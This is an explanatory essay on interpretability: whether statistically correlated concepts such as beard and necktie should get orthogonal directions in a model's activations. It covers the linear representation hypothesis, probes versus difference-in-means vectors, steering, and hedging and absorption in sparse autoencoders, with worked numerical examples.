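# Should statistically correlated human concepts occupy independent directions inside a model?

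## Concepts as directions in a model

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers beforehand, but interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, activations further along the "happy" direction tend to come from happier text, and pushing an activation along that direction tends to make the output happier.

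Concepts that often occur together in the training data tend to have overlapping directions. Some methods force these directions to be at right angles to each other. Researchers disagree about whether this isolates a concept or distorts what the network has learned, and the answer depends largely on how the direction will be used.

CelebA is a public collection of celebrity portraits with yes/no labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in it, since both appear on men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each attribute inside two image classifiers. Up to a constant factor, their basic measurement is a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation of the photographs with the attribute minus the average activation of those without it. Attributes that share photographs, such as beard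 and necktie, had similar directions, and attributes that rarely appear together, such as mustache and makeup, had opposed ones. Directions also overlapped in a generative model, which can turn an altered activation back into a picture. Adding the "necktie" direction gave a face a necktie, but also a mustache and eyeglasses. When the researchers recomputed the directions with a penalty on overlap, the "necktie" direction added a necktie and little else.

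*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) had already found overlap among the vectors for 13 CelebA attributes. The vector for "bald" correlates positively with those for "gray hair" and "eyeglasses" and negatively with the one for "young", while the vector for "smiling" correlates with almost none of the others. Separating such directions is useful for editing one attribute of a photograph, but it may discard part of what the network learned about an attribute such as neckties.

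### Vectors, angles and correlations

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. In open language models of modest size, d is a few thousand, but two dimensions are enough to show the geometry.

The dot product of two vectors u and v multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_dv_d. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity,

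cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. If u has length 1, the projection of v onto u is (v·u)u, the part of v that lies along u.

For example, a model might represent "beard" as u = (1, 0) and "necktie" as v = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The projection of v onto u is (0.6, 0), so adding one unit of "necktie" to an activation also moves it 0.6 units along "beard", which is the same problem as the unwanted mustache.

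Correlation is a different quantity, and it belongs to the photographs. Suppose that of 100 photographs 30 show a beard, 10 show a necktie and 8 show both. If the two attributes had nothing to do with each other, one would expect about 3 photographs with both. The correlation between the yes/no labels is

(0.08 − 0.30 × 0.10) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.36.

If two labels have a correlation of 0.36, the cosine between their directions in a model need not be 0.36 or any other particular value. Erogullari and colleagues compared the table of label correlations for CelebA with the table of cosines between directions and found the same blocks of attributes in both. This is an empirical finding about the networks they tested and their way of measuring.

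### Reading, steering and erasing

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial language model. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions.

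Reading a concept means taking the dot product of an activation with a vector, the reading direction, to estimate how much of the concept is present. A linear probe is a reading direction fitted to labelled examples. For example, the reading for "terrified" in the model's later layers is higher when a user's message mentions 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when an otherwise identical message mentions 1,000 mg.

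Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector on the words naming an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

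The simplest way to erase a concept from an activation h is to subtract the projection of h onto the concept's direction. If u is that direction, with length 1, this replaces h with h − (h·u)u, whose dot product with u is zero. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) applied projections of this kind to pictures of faces to erase six attributes, including beard, mustache and glasses. The emotion study's vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text and projected those out of every emotion vector.

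Different uses of a vector are easy to confuse because a computer stores the same list of numbers for each. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of a well-known vector that Arditi and colleagues computed for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline requests. Steering with the vector and erasing it both worked, and both results were counted as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length matters in steering, because a longer vector pushes harder, while erasing depends only on the line along which the vector points.

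The emotion vectors also suggest that overlap is not always a fault. Fear and anxiety have high cosine similarity, as do sadness and grief, while joy and sadness have negative similarity. Making all 171 vectors orthogonal would remove the similarity between fear and anxiety, which most people would consider part of what the words mean. Neckties and mustaches, by contrast, are correlated only because they often appear on the same people, and cosine similarity alone does not distinguish this kind of correlation from similarity in meaning.

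### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all three uses stands an assumption about how networks store information. In symbols, for an input x with activation h(x),

h(x) ≈ z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_m(x)a_m.

Here zᵢ(x) is the value of concept i in the input (how much beard, say), and aᵢ is its writing direction, the vector that the network adds when the concept is present. The hypothesis that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea is older than the name and goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The version that popularized the term, a weighted sum of directions, comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on toy models and is quoted in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Recent formal treatments, such as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), usually add that only a few of the values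 are nonzero for any one input.

The sum describes how concepts are encoded in an activation, but not whether a dot product can recover them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat recovery as a separate claim, which they call linear accessibility: for each concept there is a reading direction bᵢ such that bᵢ·h(x) is within a small error of zᵢ(x). People had often treated the two claims as one.

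It is also unclear how much of a network the sum covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all their features this way. ("Feature" is the usual word for any variable a network represents, whether or not humans have a name for it.) He thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative. His main worry was that a network can be able to do something without having a variable that represents it. A chess program's ability to move knights correctly might be spread over many small circuits, none of which contains a variable for how knights move. Smith has since written that he hedged too much and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong in the title.

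The weak version, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and most of them meant something like the weak version. If a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis covers only some concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. With those four fixed, the claim can be tested by checking whether some linear function of the activation predicts the concept's value with an average error below a stated tolerance.

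Their best illustration of why the definition matters is a small network that other researchers had trained on Othello move sequences. Linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were 99 per cent accurate, while probes for "black piece" and "white piece" were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Someone who tried only the colour probes might have wrongly concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear way. The choice of relation matters too. In two open models, relations that are frequent in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, but rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

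Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but showing that later layers use it requires intervening on the activation and checking whether the output changes. So "the beard and necktie directions overlap" is a claim about one classifier, at one layer, with CelebA's labels and photographs, and by itself it concerns only how the representation forms.

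The best-known counterexamples to the strong version are the days of the week and the months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in calendar order around circles. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. How much this counts against linear representation depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues note that the circles lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions and are linear in that sense. Anthropic concluded that what matters is whether features add and scale, however many dimensions each occupies.

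Later work on these circles shows that the shape of a representation is weak evidence about how the network computes with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B behaves like seven separate states, with no meaningful values between them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model adds months by converting them into ordinary numbers and using its general base-10 addition.

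### What the hypothesis leaves open about angles

No angle appears anywhere in the sum. The writing directions may be orthogonal, or they may nearly coincide, and the formula holds equally well.

Concepts can be read separately even when their writing directions overlap. Suppose the beard at (1, 0) and the necktie at (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example are writing directions. A face with beard value 2 and necktie value 1 then has the activation 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with the beard's writing direction gives 2.6, which is too high because it includes 0.6 from the necktie. But the reading direction (1, −0.75) gives the correct beard value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and (0, 1.25) gives the correct necktie value, 1. Garg and colleagues make the same point with "cat" and "happy". To read a concept without interference, its reading direction must be orthogonal to the other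 concepts' writing directions. They also construct sets of concepts whose writing directions all point almost the same way, and show that linear probes can still recover every value to within a small error if few concepts are active at once.

When writing directions are not orthogonal, separating the concepts requires longer reading directions, which amplify random noise in the activation. Both reading directions in the example have length 1.25, so they amplify the noise by a quarter. At a cosine of 0.99 between the writing directions, the factor would be about seven. Garg and colleagues prove that if no writing or reading vector may be longer than 1, the writing directions of different concepts must become orthogonal as the permitted error shrinks to zero. The hypothesis therefore implies orthogonality only with an added limit on lengths, and whether real networks respect such a limit is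 an empirical question. Some statements of the hypothesis, including the one Engels and colleagues start from, assume near-orthogonality, which may be why people so often take it to be part of the hypothesis.

The angles also depend on the coordinates. Applying the linear map that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) to every activation changes the cosine between the writing directions from 0.6 to 0. The beard and necktie values stay the same, and a suitably adjusted probe reads them as before. Yao and colleagues observe that none of the common formulations of the hypothesis needs a way to measure angles; researchers use cosines in the evidence they offer for it.

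In some parts of a language model, the angles between vectors can change without affecting the model's outputs. An attention head, the component that moves information between words, compares two sets of vectors by their dot products. In the standard design, one can apply any invertible linear map to the first set and compensate in the second so that the dot products stay the same. Cosines within either set therefore don't reflect what the model computes. This particular freedom does not affect the main stream of activations between layers, where most researchers measure their directions, and cosines there are easier to defend.

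If the hypothesis does not fix the angles between directions, the angles that researchers find need another explanation. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a lecture for students, Bau (2024) asks why the vectors for independent features are not at right angles, and contrasts two answers. The first is superposition, in which a network with more features than dimensions has to let some of them overlap. The second, from Park, Choe and Veitch, is that the directions are orthogonal if one measures angles in a way suited to concepts that can each vary without the other. "Independent" means something different in each answer. In the superposition experiments, the features are random numbers that the experimenters drew separately. Park, Choe and Veitch require only that every combination of the concepts be possible, even if some combinations are rare in the data.

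## What "independent" can mean

People who call two concepts independent may be describing a dataset, the meanings of the concepts, the vectors in a model, or what happens when someone alters the model's activations. They use the word in six senses, and people who argue for orthogonal directions often start with one sense and draw a conclusion that uses another.

### Frequencies in the data

Two variables are statistically independent if the value of one carries no information about the other, so that the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Gender and profession fail this test. Suppose a collection of 100 short biographies describes 50 women and 50 men, and 20 of these people are nurses, 18 of them women. Independence would require 10 female nurses. The correlation between the labels "woman" and "nurse" is

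(0.18 − 0.50 × 0.20) / √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40.

Two yes/no labels are statistically independent exactly when their correlation is zero. For other variables, zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, although x determines x².

Whether two concepts are independent also depends on what one samples from. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) assumes that knowing a word drawn at random from a model's vocabulary is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. A footnote restricts this assumption to the vocabulary. In running text, language and gender may well be correlated, for instance if the French documents in a collection are mostly about men.

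Range independence is a weaker condition. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* to explain why some neurons encode a single variable and others a mixture. Two variables are range-independent when the extreme values of one occur with the extreme values of the other, however rarely. For yes/no concepts, this means that all four combinations appear in the data. The biographies meet this condition only because they include two male nurses. Removing those two people would raise the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.46, but the variables would no longer be range-independent. Dorrell and colleagues proved that in a simple energy-saving network, range independence is enough for each neuron to encode one variable, even if the variables are correlated.

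Rare exceptions matter to researchers who fit probes, too. If every nurse were a woman and every woman a nurse, the two labels would be identical. Mueller, Lee and colleagues point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions make it possible in theory.

### What the concepts allow

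Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept as something one can change in a model's output while leaving everything else alone. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined, regardless of how often it occurs in the data. English/French and male/female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word cannot switch from English to French and from English to Russian at once. Mammal and animal are not separable either, because a mammal that is not an animal is a contradiction.

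Causal separability doesn't depend on how often combinations of concepts occur. Gender and profession would still be causally separable if the biographies didn't include the two male nurses, because a biography could still sensibly describe a male nurse. But if all four combinations of two yes/no concepts occur in correctly labelled data, then all four are possible, so the concepts are causally separable.

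### Angles between vectors

Linear independence and orthogonality are properties of directions in a particular model at a particular layer. A set of directions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For two directions, this means that neither is a multiple of the other. Orthogonality is stricter and requires the dot product of every pair to be zero. The beard and necktie directions from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.6, so they are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

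Correlation and orthogonality are easy to confuse because a correlation is itself a cosine. The beard labels of 100 photographs form a list of 100 numbers, and so do the necktie labels. After each list's average is subtracted from its entries, the cosine between the two lists is their correlation, which was 0.36 in the earlier example. Uncorrelated labels are therefore orthogonal in a space with one dimension per photograph, whereas interpretability researchers measure directions in a space with one dimension per entry of the activation. Geometry alone does not connect the angles in the two spaces, so any connection has to come from how the network learned or how researchers measured the directions.

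Directions can also overlap for reasons unrelated to frequency. Suppose a model places the English, French and Russian versions of a word at the corners of a triangle, each equally far from the other two. The steps from English to French and from English to Russian are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Making the two steps orthogonal without changing their lengths would put French and Russian 41 per cent further from each other than either is from English.

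A d-dimensional space can hold at most d linearly independent directions and at most d mutually orthogonal ones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three freely varying concepts in a plane, whose directions cannot all be orthogonal, so changing one concept disturbs the others. The three directions cannot be linearly independent either.

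### What happens when someone changes one concept

Independence under intervention is a property of the model's behaviour. Researchers test for it by changing one concept inside the model, usually by steering, and checking whether the other concept's expression in the output stays the same. Mueller and colleagues steer towards one concept, such as past tense, and record how much a probe's estimates for the others (voice, sentiment and subject matter) change.

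Mueller and colleagues distinguish independence under intervention from disjointness, which holds when the effects of two steering vectors add up. For example, vectors for past tense and positive sentiment might each also push the text towards science. If the two pushes add up exactly, the vectors are disjoint, but neither concept is independent of science under intervention. Nearly all the pairs they tested were disjoint, although steering one concept often affected several others.

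This kind of independence can hold one way but not the other, whereas orthogonality is always mutual. Replacing a dog with a lizard changes whether "mammal" applies but not whether "animal" does, while replacing the dog with a stone changes both.

In practice, people often want independence under intervention. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-screening model that is allowed to represent an applicant's gender, so long as its score stays the same when only the gender changes. This requirement doesn't constrain the angle between the directions for "gender" and "qualified".

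*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that when a steering vector reliably makes a model more polite, this shows that the vector can be used to control politeness, but further evidence is needed to show that the model computes with a separate politeness variable.

The phrase "changing only one concept" can also be circular. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with an invented dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia predicts that intervening on a quantity B will not change another quantity, A. Omar sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well, so his attempt does not count. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, no experiment can refute her prediction. Researchers can avoid this problem in steering experiments by fixing the vector,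 layer and strength before they look at the side effects.

### Four pairs of concepts

The table applies the six notions to the pairs discussed so far. "Measure" marks the cells that depend on the model.

| | Gender and profession | English/French and male/female | English/French and English/Russian | Mammal and animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically independent | No: most nurses are women | Roughly, across a vocabulary; perhaps not in running text | No: a French word is not Russian | No: every mammal is an animal |
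| Range-independent | Yes, if the data include a few male nurses | Yes, if all four combinations occur | No | No |
| Causally separable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linearly independent | Measure | Measure | Yes, unless the three languages lie on one line | Measure |
| Orthogonal | Measure | Measure | No, if the languages are equally far apart | Measure; overlap is likely |
| Independent under intervention | Measure | Measure | No: making a Russian text French removes the Russian | No: what stops being an animal stops being a mammal |

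Gender and profession are the difficult case for anyone deciding whether to separate directions. They are correlated in almost any real collection of text, yet causally separable, meaning that either can be changed without changing the other. Neither fact determines whether a model represents them in orthogonal directions. Park, Choe and Veitch measure angles with a new causal inner product, which is defined so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal. With ordinary cosines, whether the directions are orthogonal has to be measured.

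### Reading directions and writing directions

Neuroscientists faced a closely related problem with recordings of brain activity. A brain-computer interface has to detect a mental state from electrodes, while a surgeon has to know which tissue produces that state. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the two tasks need different vectors. Detecting the state takes an "extraction filter", which is a reading direction, and locating its source takes an "activation pattern", which is a writing direction.

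In the simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1). Its two weights are equal in size, but the brain signal appears only in the first recording, so the writing direction is (1, 0). A surgeon who mistook the reading direction for a map of the brain signal could cut in the wrong place.

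The same thing happens when the unwanted part is random noise. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions differ by 3 units in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the channel with no signal to cancel noise.

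Multiplying the reading direction by the covariance matrix of the data gives the writing direction, provided that the reading is uncorrelated with whatever else the data contain. In this example, even the covariance matrix of the noise is enough, and the product, (0.42, 0), lies along channel 1. The reading and writing directions are the same for every signal only when the channels have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

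*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied the distinction to concept vectors in neural networks. In its simulated activations, a classifier's weights deviated from the true concept direction to cancel out distracting variation, while a vector fitted as a pattern recovered that direction. Erogullari and colleagues used such pattern vectors for the beard and necktie concepts, so the overlap they found was between estimates of writing directions.

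Written in symbols, the earlier beard and necktie example gives the cost of overlap at any angle. Let u and v be the two writing directions, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6, and let the activation be

h = z₁u + z₂v + noise.

Plain projection onto u picks up 0.6z₂ along with z₁. The reading direction that avoids this is u minus its projection onto v, rescaled so that its dot product with u is 1:

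r = (u − 0.6v) / 0.64,

This is the earlier vector (1, −0.75). Its length is 1.25, so it increases the noise by 25 per cent if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

If the cosine between the two writing directions is c, the reading direction has length 1/√(1 − c²). That is only 1.05 at a cosine of 0.3, but 2.3 at 0.9. A suitable reading direction exists unless c is exactly 1 or −1, where one writing direction is a multiple of the other. The two concepts can therefore be read separately whenever their writing directions are linearly independent, and making those directions orthogonal only lowers the noise.

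Removing all the interference is not always worth the extra noise. Once the constant offset is subtracted, the plain projection's remaining error is the ordinary noise plus 0.6 times the variation in z₂. The exact reading has a smaller average squared error only if the standard deviation of z₂ is more than 1.25 times that of the noise. A probe fitted to data generally reaches a compromise between interference and noise. It may also use correlations between the concepts themselves. Park, Choe and Veitch observe that a probe for French can learn to respond to maleness if the French texts are mostly about men.

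A direction that works well for reading a concept can be a poor one to add to an activation. Multiplied out, r equals about 1.56u − 0.94v, so steering with this "beard" probe adds 1.56 units of beard and also removes 0.94 units of necktie. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch. A probe is a function applied to activations, and adding it as if it were a displacement is justified only when the space has ordinary flat geometry. They argue that this is the wrong geometry for activations that directly determine a model's output probabilities.

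In some cases the mismatch reverses the effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports vectors in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted.

### The argument for forced orthogonality

Erogullari and colleagues blame the overlap between directions on correlations in the dataset, and they interpret a cosine near 0 as a sign of "orthogonality and independence". They add that a layer usually has far more dimensions than there are concepts of interest, so there is room to make every pair orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* describes similar reasoning about language models, which goes from causally separable concepts to orthogonal directions and from there to steering without side effects. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and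 a conclusion:

1. The concepts can vary separately.
2. The measured overlap comes from the data sample and not from the model.
3. Later layers read a concept by plain projection onto its direction.
4. So orthogonal directions isolate the concepts, and changing one leaves the other's expression unchanged.

The first premise, causal separability, holds for beards and neckties but not for mammals and animals. Causal separability alone implies nothing about angles, since z₁ and z₂ in the worked example can take any values while the cosine between u and v stays at 0.6.

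The justification for changing the vectors depends on the second premise. If a classifier really represents beards and neckties in orthogonal directions, and they overlap only in the researcher's estimates, orthogonalisation may correct a measurement error. If the classifier represents them at a cosine of 0.6, orthogonalisation replaces at least one of its directions with a different one. Having spare dimensions doesn't help determine which is true, because a network with room for orthogonal directions may not use them.

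The conclusion depends on the third premise, which people seldom state. Suppose the classifier's own directions for beards and neckties, u and v, have a cosine of 0.6, and a researcher replaces v with v − 0.6u, which is orthogonal to u. If later layers read beards by projecting onto u, adding the new vector leaves the beard reading unchanged, while adding v would have raised it by 0.6. If later layers use r instead, adding v leaves the reading unchanged, and adding the new vector lowers it by 0.6.

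## How correlated data mix the directions that researchers measure

The argument for forced orthogonality assumes that measured overlap comes from the data sample, not the model. This assumption can be correct, since a moderate correlation in the sample is enough to produce a large overlap.

### Overlap from an orthogonal model

Suppose a model represents "beard" and "necktie" along orthogonal unit vectors u and v. Each attribute appears in half of the photographs, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.5, so out of every eight photographs, three show both attributes, three show neither, one shows only a beard and one shows only a necktie. Ignoring any constant offset, the activation is z₁u + z₂v, where z₁ is 1 if the photograph shows a beard and 0 otherwise, and z₂ is defined the same way for a necktie.

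Three of the four bearded people wear a necktie, so the average activation with a beard is u + 0.75v. One of the four people without a beard wears one, so the average without a beard is 0.25v. The difference-in-means vector for "beard" is therefore

(u + 0.75v) − 0.25v = u + 0.5v.

The same steps give v + 0.5u for "necktie". The dot product of the two vectors is 1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The concepts are at right angles in the model, but the measured vectors are only 37 degrees apart. More photographs of the same kind would not remove the extra 0.5v, because it comes from the correlation in the data and not from sampling noise.

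When two correlated concepts have different frequencies, the vector measured for the rarer one contains more of the other. The earlier collection of 100 photographs had 30 beards, 10 neckties and 8 people with both. If the writing directions were orthogonal, the beard vector would be u + 0.24v and the necktie vector v + 0.56u, with a cosine of 0.67. Adding this necktie vector to an activation would also add more than half of u, the beard direction. We would therefore expect facial hair to appear with the necktie, as it did in Erogullari and colleagues' pictures, even if the model wrote the two concepts in orthogonal directions.

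A least-squares probe, whose weights minimise the average squared error in predicting z₁, does better on the eight photographs. Without noise, the dot product with u gives z₁ exactly, so the probe is u in spite of the correlation. Now add random noise with a variance of 0.25 in each direction, as large as the variance of each attribute. The best weights a on u and b on v satisfy

0.5a + 0.125b = 0.25 and 0.125a + 0.5b = 0.125,

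which gives a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.13. The probe points along u + 0.29v. The reading along u is no longer reliable, and a necktie makes a beard more likely, so some weight on v improves the prediction. The necktie probe points along v + 0.29u, and the cosine between the two is 0.53. With still more noise, the probes approach the difference-in-means vectors.

This mixing disappears if the four combinations are equally common. Half of the people with beards and half of those without then wear neckties, so the two groups' averages differ by exactly u.

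| Method and data | Beard vector | Cosine with the necktie vector |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, correlated photographs | u + 0.5v | 0.80 |
| Probe, correlated photographs, no noise | u | 0 |
| Probe, correlated photographs, with noise | u + 0.29v | 0.53 |
| Either method, balanced photographs | u | 0 |

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran a similar comparison on language-model activations. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. They computed each steering vector as a concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed dataset, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction,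 and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. Subtracting the vector's projection onto the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed vector still contained the concept.

Random labelling errors distort the direction less. If someone mislabels photographs at random, both averages move towards the overall average, so the difference between them gets shorter but does not turn. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that examples of a second behaviour turned a steering vector towards that behaviour, while random mislabelling did not turn it systematically. A robust estimator of the mean, which discounts outliers, partly corrected the direction in some cases. In one case where the two behaviours were correlated, it moved the vector even closer to the second behaviour.

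### Concept activation vectors

People who study image models usually call a measured direction a concept activation vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the original method. Researchers collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures for comparison, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A common variant takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets of pictures. Both results are called concept activation vectors, but the classifier gives a reading direction, while the difference between averages estimates a writing direction, which Haufe and colleagues call an "activation pattern".

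*Navigating Neural Space* compared pattern vectors with classifier weights on real networks by adding known concepts to the data. For example, the researchers added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs. This let them produce each picture with and without the timestamp and take the change in activation as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern vectors were closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights were better at separating pictures with the timestamp from those without.

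Patterns are therefore the better estimate of a writing direction when the distracting variation is unrelated to the concept, but they do worse when the two are correlated. The covariance formula of Haufe and colleagues fails for the same reason in the eight photographs, where the beard reading is correlated with neckties. Multiplying the correct, noiseless reading direction u by the covariance matrix gives a multiple of u + 0.5v, so the correction introduces an error.

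*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same warning about networks that have learned a shortcut, and advises taking all the examples from one class. For instance, if time stamps appear mostly on melanomas, comparing stamped melanomas with unstamped ones keeps the diagnosis fixed.

The mixture can also mislead people who want to know which concepts a network relies on. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a test based on such vectors can flag a concept as important when the network never used it, because it is correlated with one that the network did use. It proposes analysing many concepts together. For the eight photographs, a regression that predicts the activation from both labels at once recovers u and v exactly, despite the correlation.

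### Sparse autoencoders and feature hedging

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, called a dictionary. Its encoder computes a value fᵢ for each entry in the list, and its decoder adds up the corresponding vectors:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_Ld_L.

Here b is a constant offset, the dᵢ are the dictionary vectors, and each vector together with its value is called a latent. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while keeping most of the values at zero. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, dᵢ is the concept's writing direction, and the encoder's weights for that latent serve as a reading direction.

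A dictionary can still mix concepts, for much the same reason as a difference in means does. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed this in *Feature Hedging* (2025) for dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has features. They called the effect feature hedging.

Suppose a dictionary for the eight photographs has room for only one latent, which is active with value 1 whenever there is a beard. The faithful choice is to give this latent the vector u. Neckties then have no latent, so the error is smallest when the offset includes their average, 0.5v. The reconstruction of every photograph is still off by 0.5 along v, a squared error of 0.25.

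Mixing the concepts lowers the average squared error to 0.1875, a quarter less than before. People without a beard have an average necktie value of 0.25, so the offset becomes 0.25v. People with a beard have an average of 0.75, so the latent's vector becomes u + 0.5v, which adds the remaining 0.5v. The dictionary now contains the same mixed vector as the difference in means, although nobody labelled any photographs. With a correlation of −0.5, the best vector would be u − 0.5v, and the beard latent would include a negative amount of necktie.

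Chanin and colleagues found these patterns in autoencoders trained on two artificial, orthogonal features. When the features were independent, a single latent learned the first feature exactly, and the offset accounted for the average of the second. When the second feature occurred in 20 per cent of cases with the first and 10 per cent of cases without it, the latent also included a positive amount of the second. Reversing the percentages made that amount negative.

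A stronger penalty on active latents removed positive mixing but not negative mixing. An encoder that responds positively to the second feature makes the latent active more often, which increases the penalty. An encoder that responds negatively to it never makes the latent more active, so the penalty has no effect. When the researchers gave the autoencoder one latent per feature, it recovered both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when the dictionary has too few latents.

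### Absorption

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has a latent for each feature, but one feature can occur only with another, as every golden retriever is a dog. Suppose a model represents "dog" along f₁ and adds an orthogonal f₂ for "golden retriever". Separate latents for f₁ and f₂ would represent a golden retriever with two values of 1, which add up to 2. A single latent along (f₁ + f₂)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with one value of about 1.41. Training with a penalty on the sum of the values therefore favours the single latent, and the "dog" latent stays off for golden retrievers. The dictionary vectors for "dog" and "golden retriever" then have a cosine of 0.71, although the model's directions f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal.

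Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and affects both the encoder and the decoder. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and leaves the vector for "dog" correct, but makes the encoder detect "dog" inaccurately. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so neither a narrow nor a wide dictionary avoids both problems.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. No latent in such a dictionary is active only when another latent is active, which rules out a "golden retriever" latent alongside a "dog" latent that fires for all dogs. Correlation alone is much less of an obstacle, because features can stay separate if, whenever one is off, the others still reach the extremes of their range. This condition is close to range independence, and it explains why a few examples of beards without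 neckties and neckties without beards can be enough to keep two highly correlated latents separate.

### Hedging in large dictionaries

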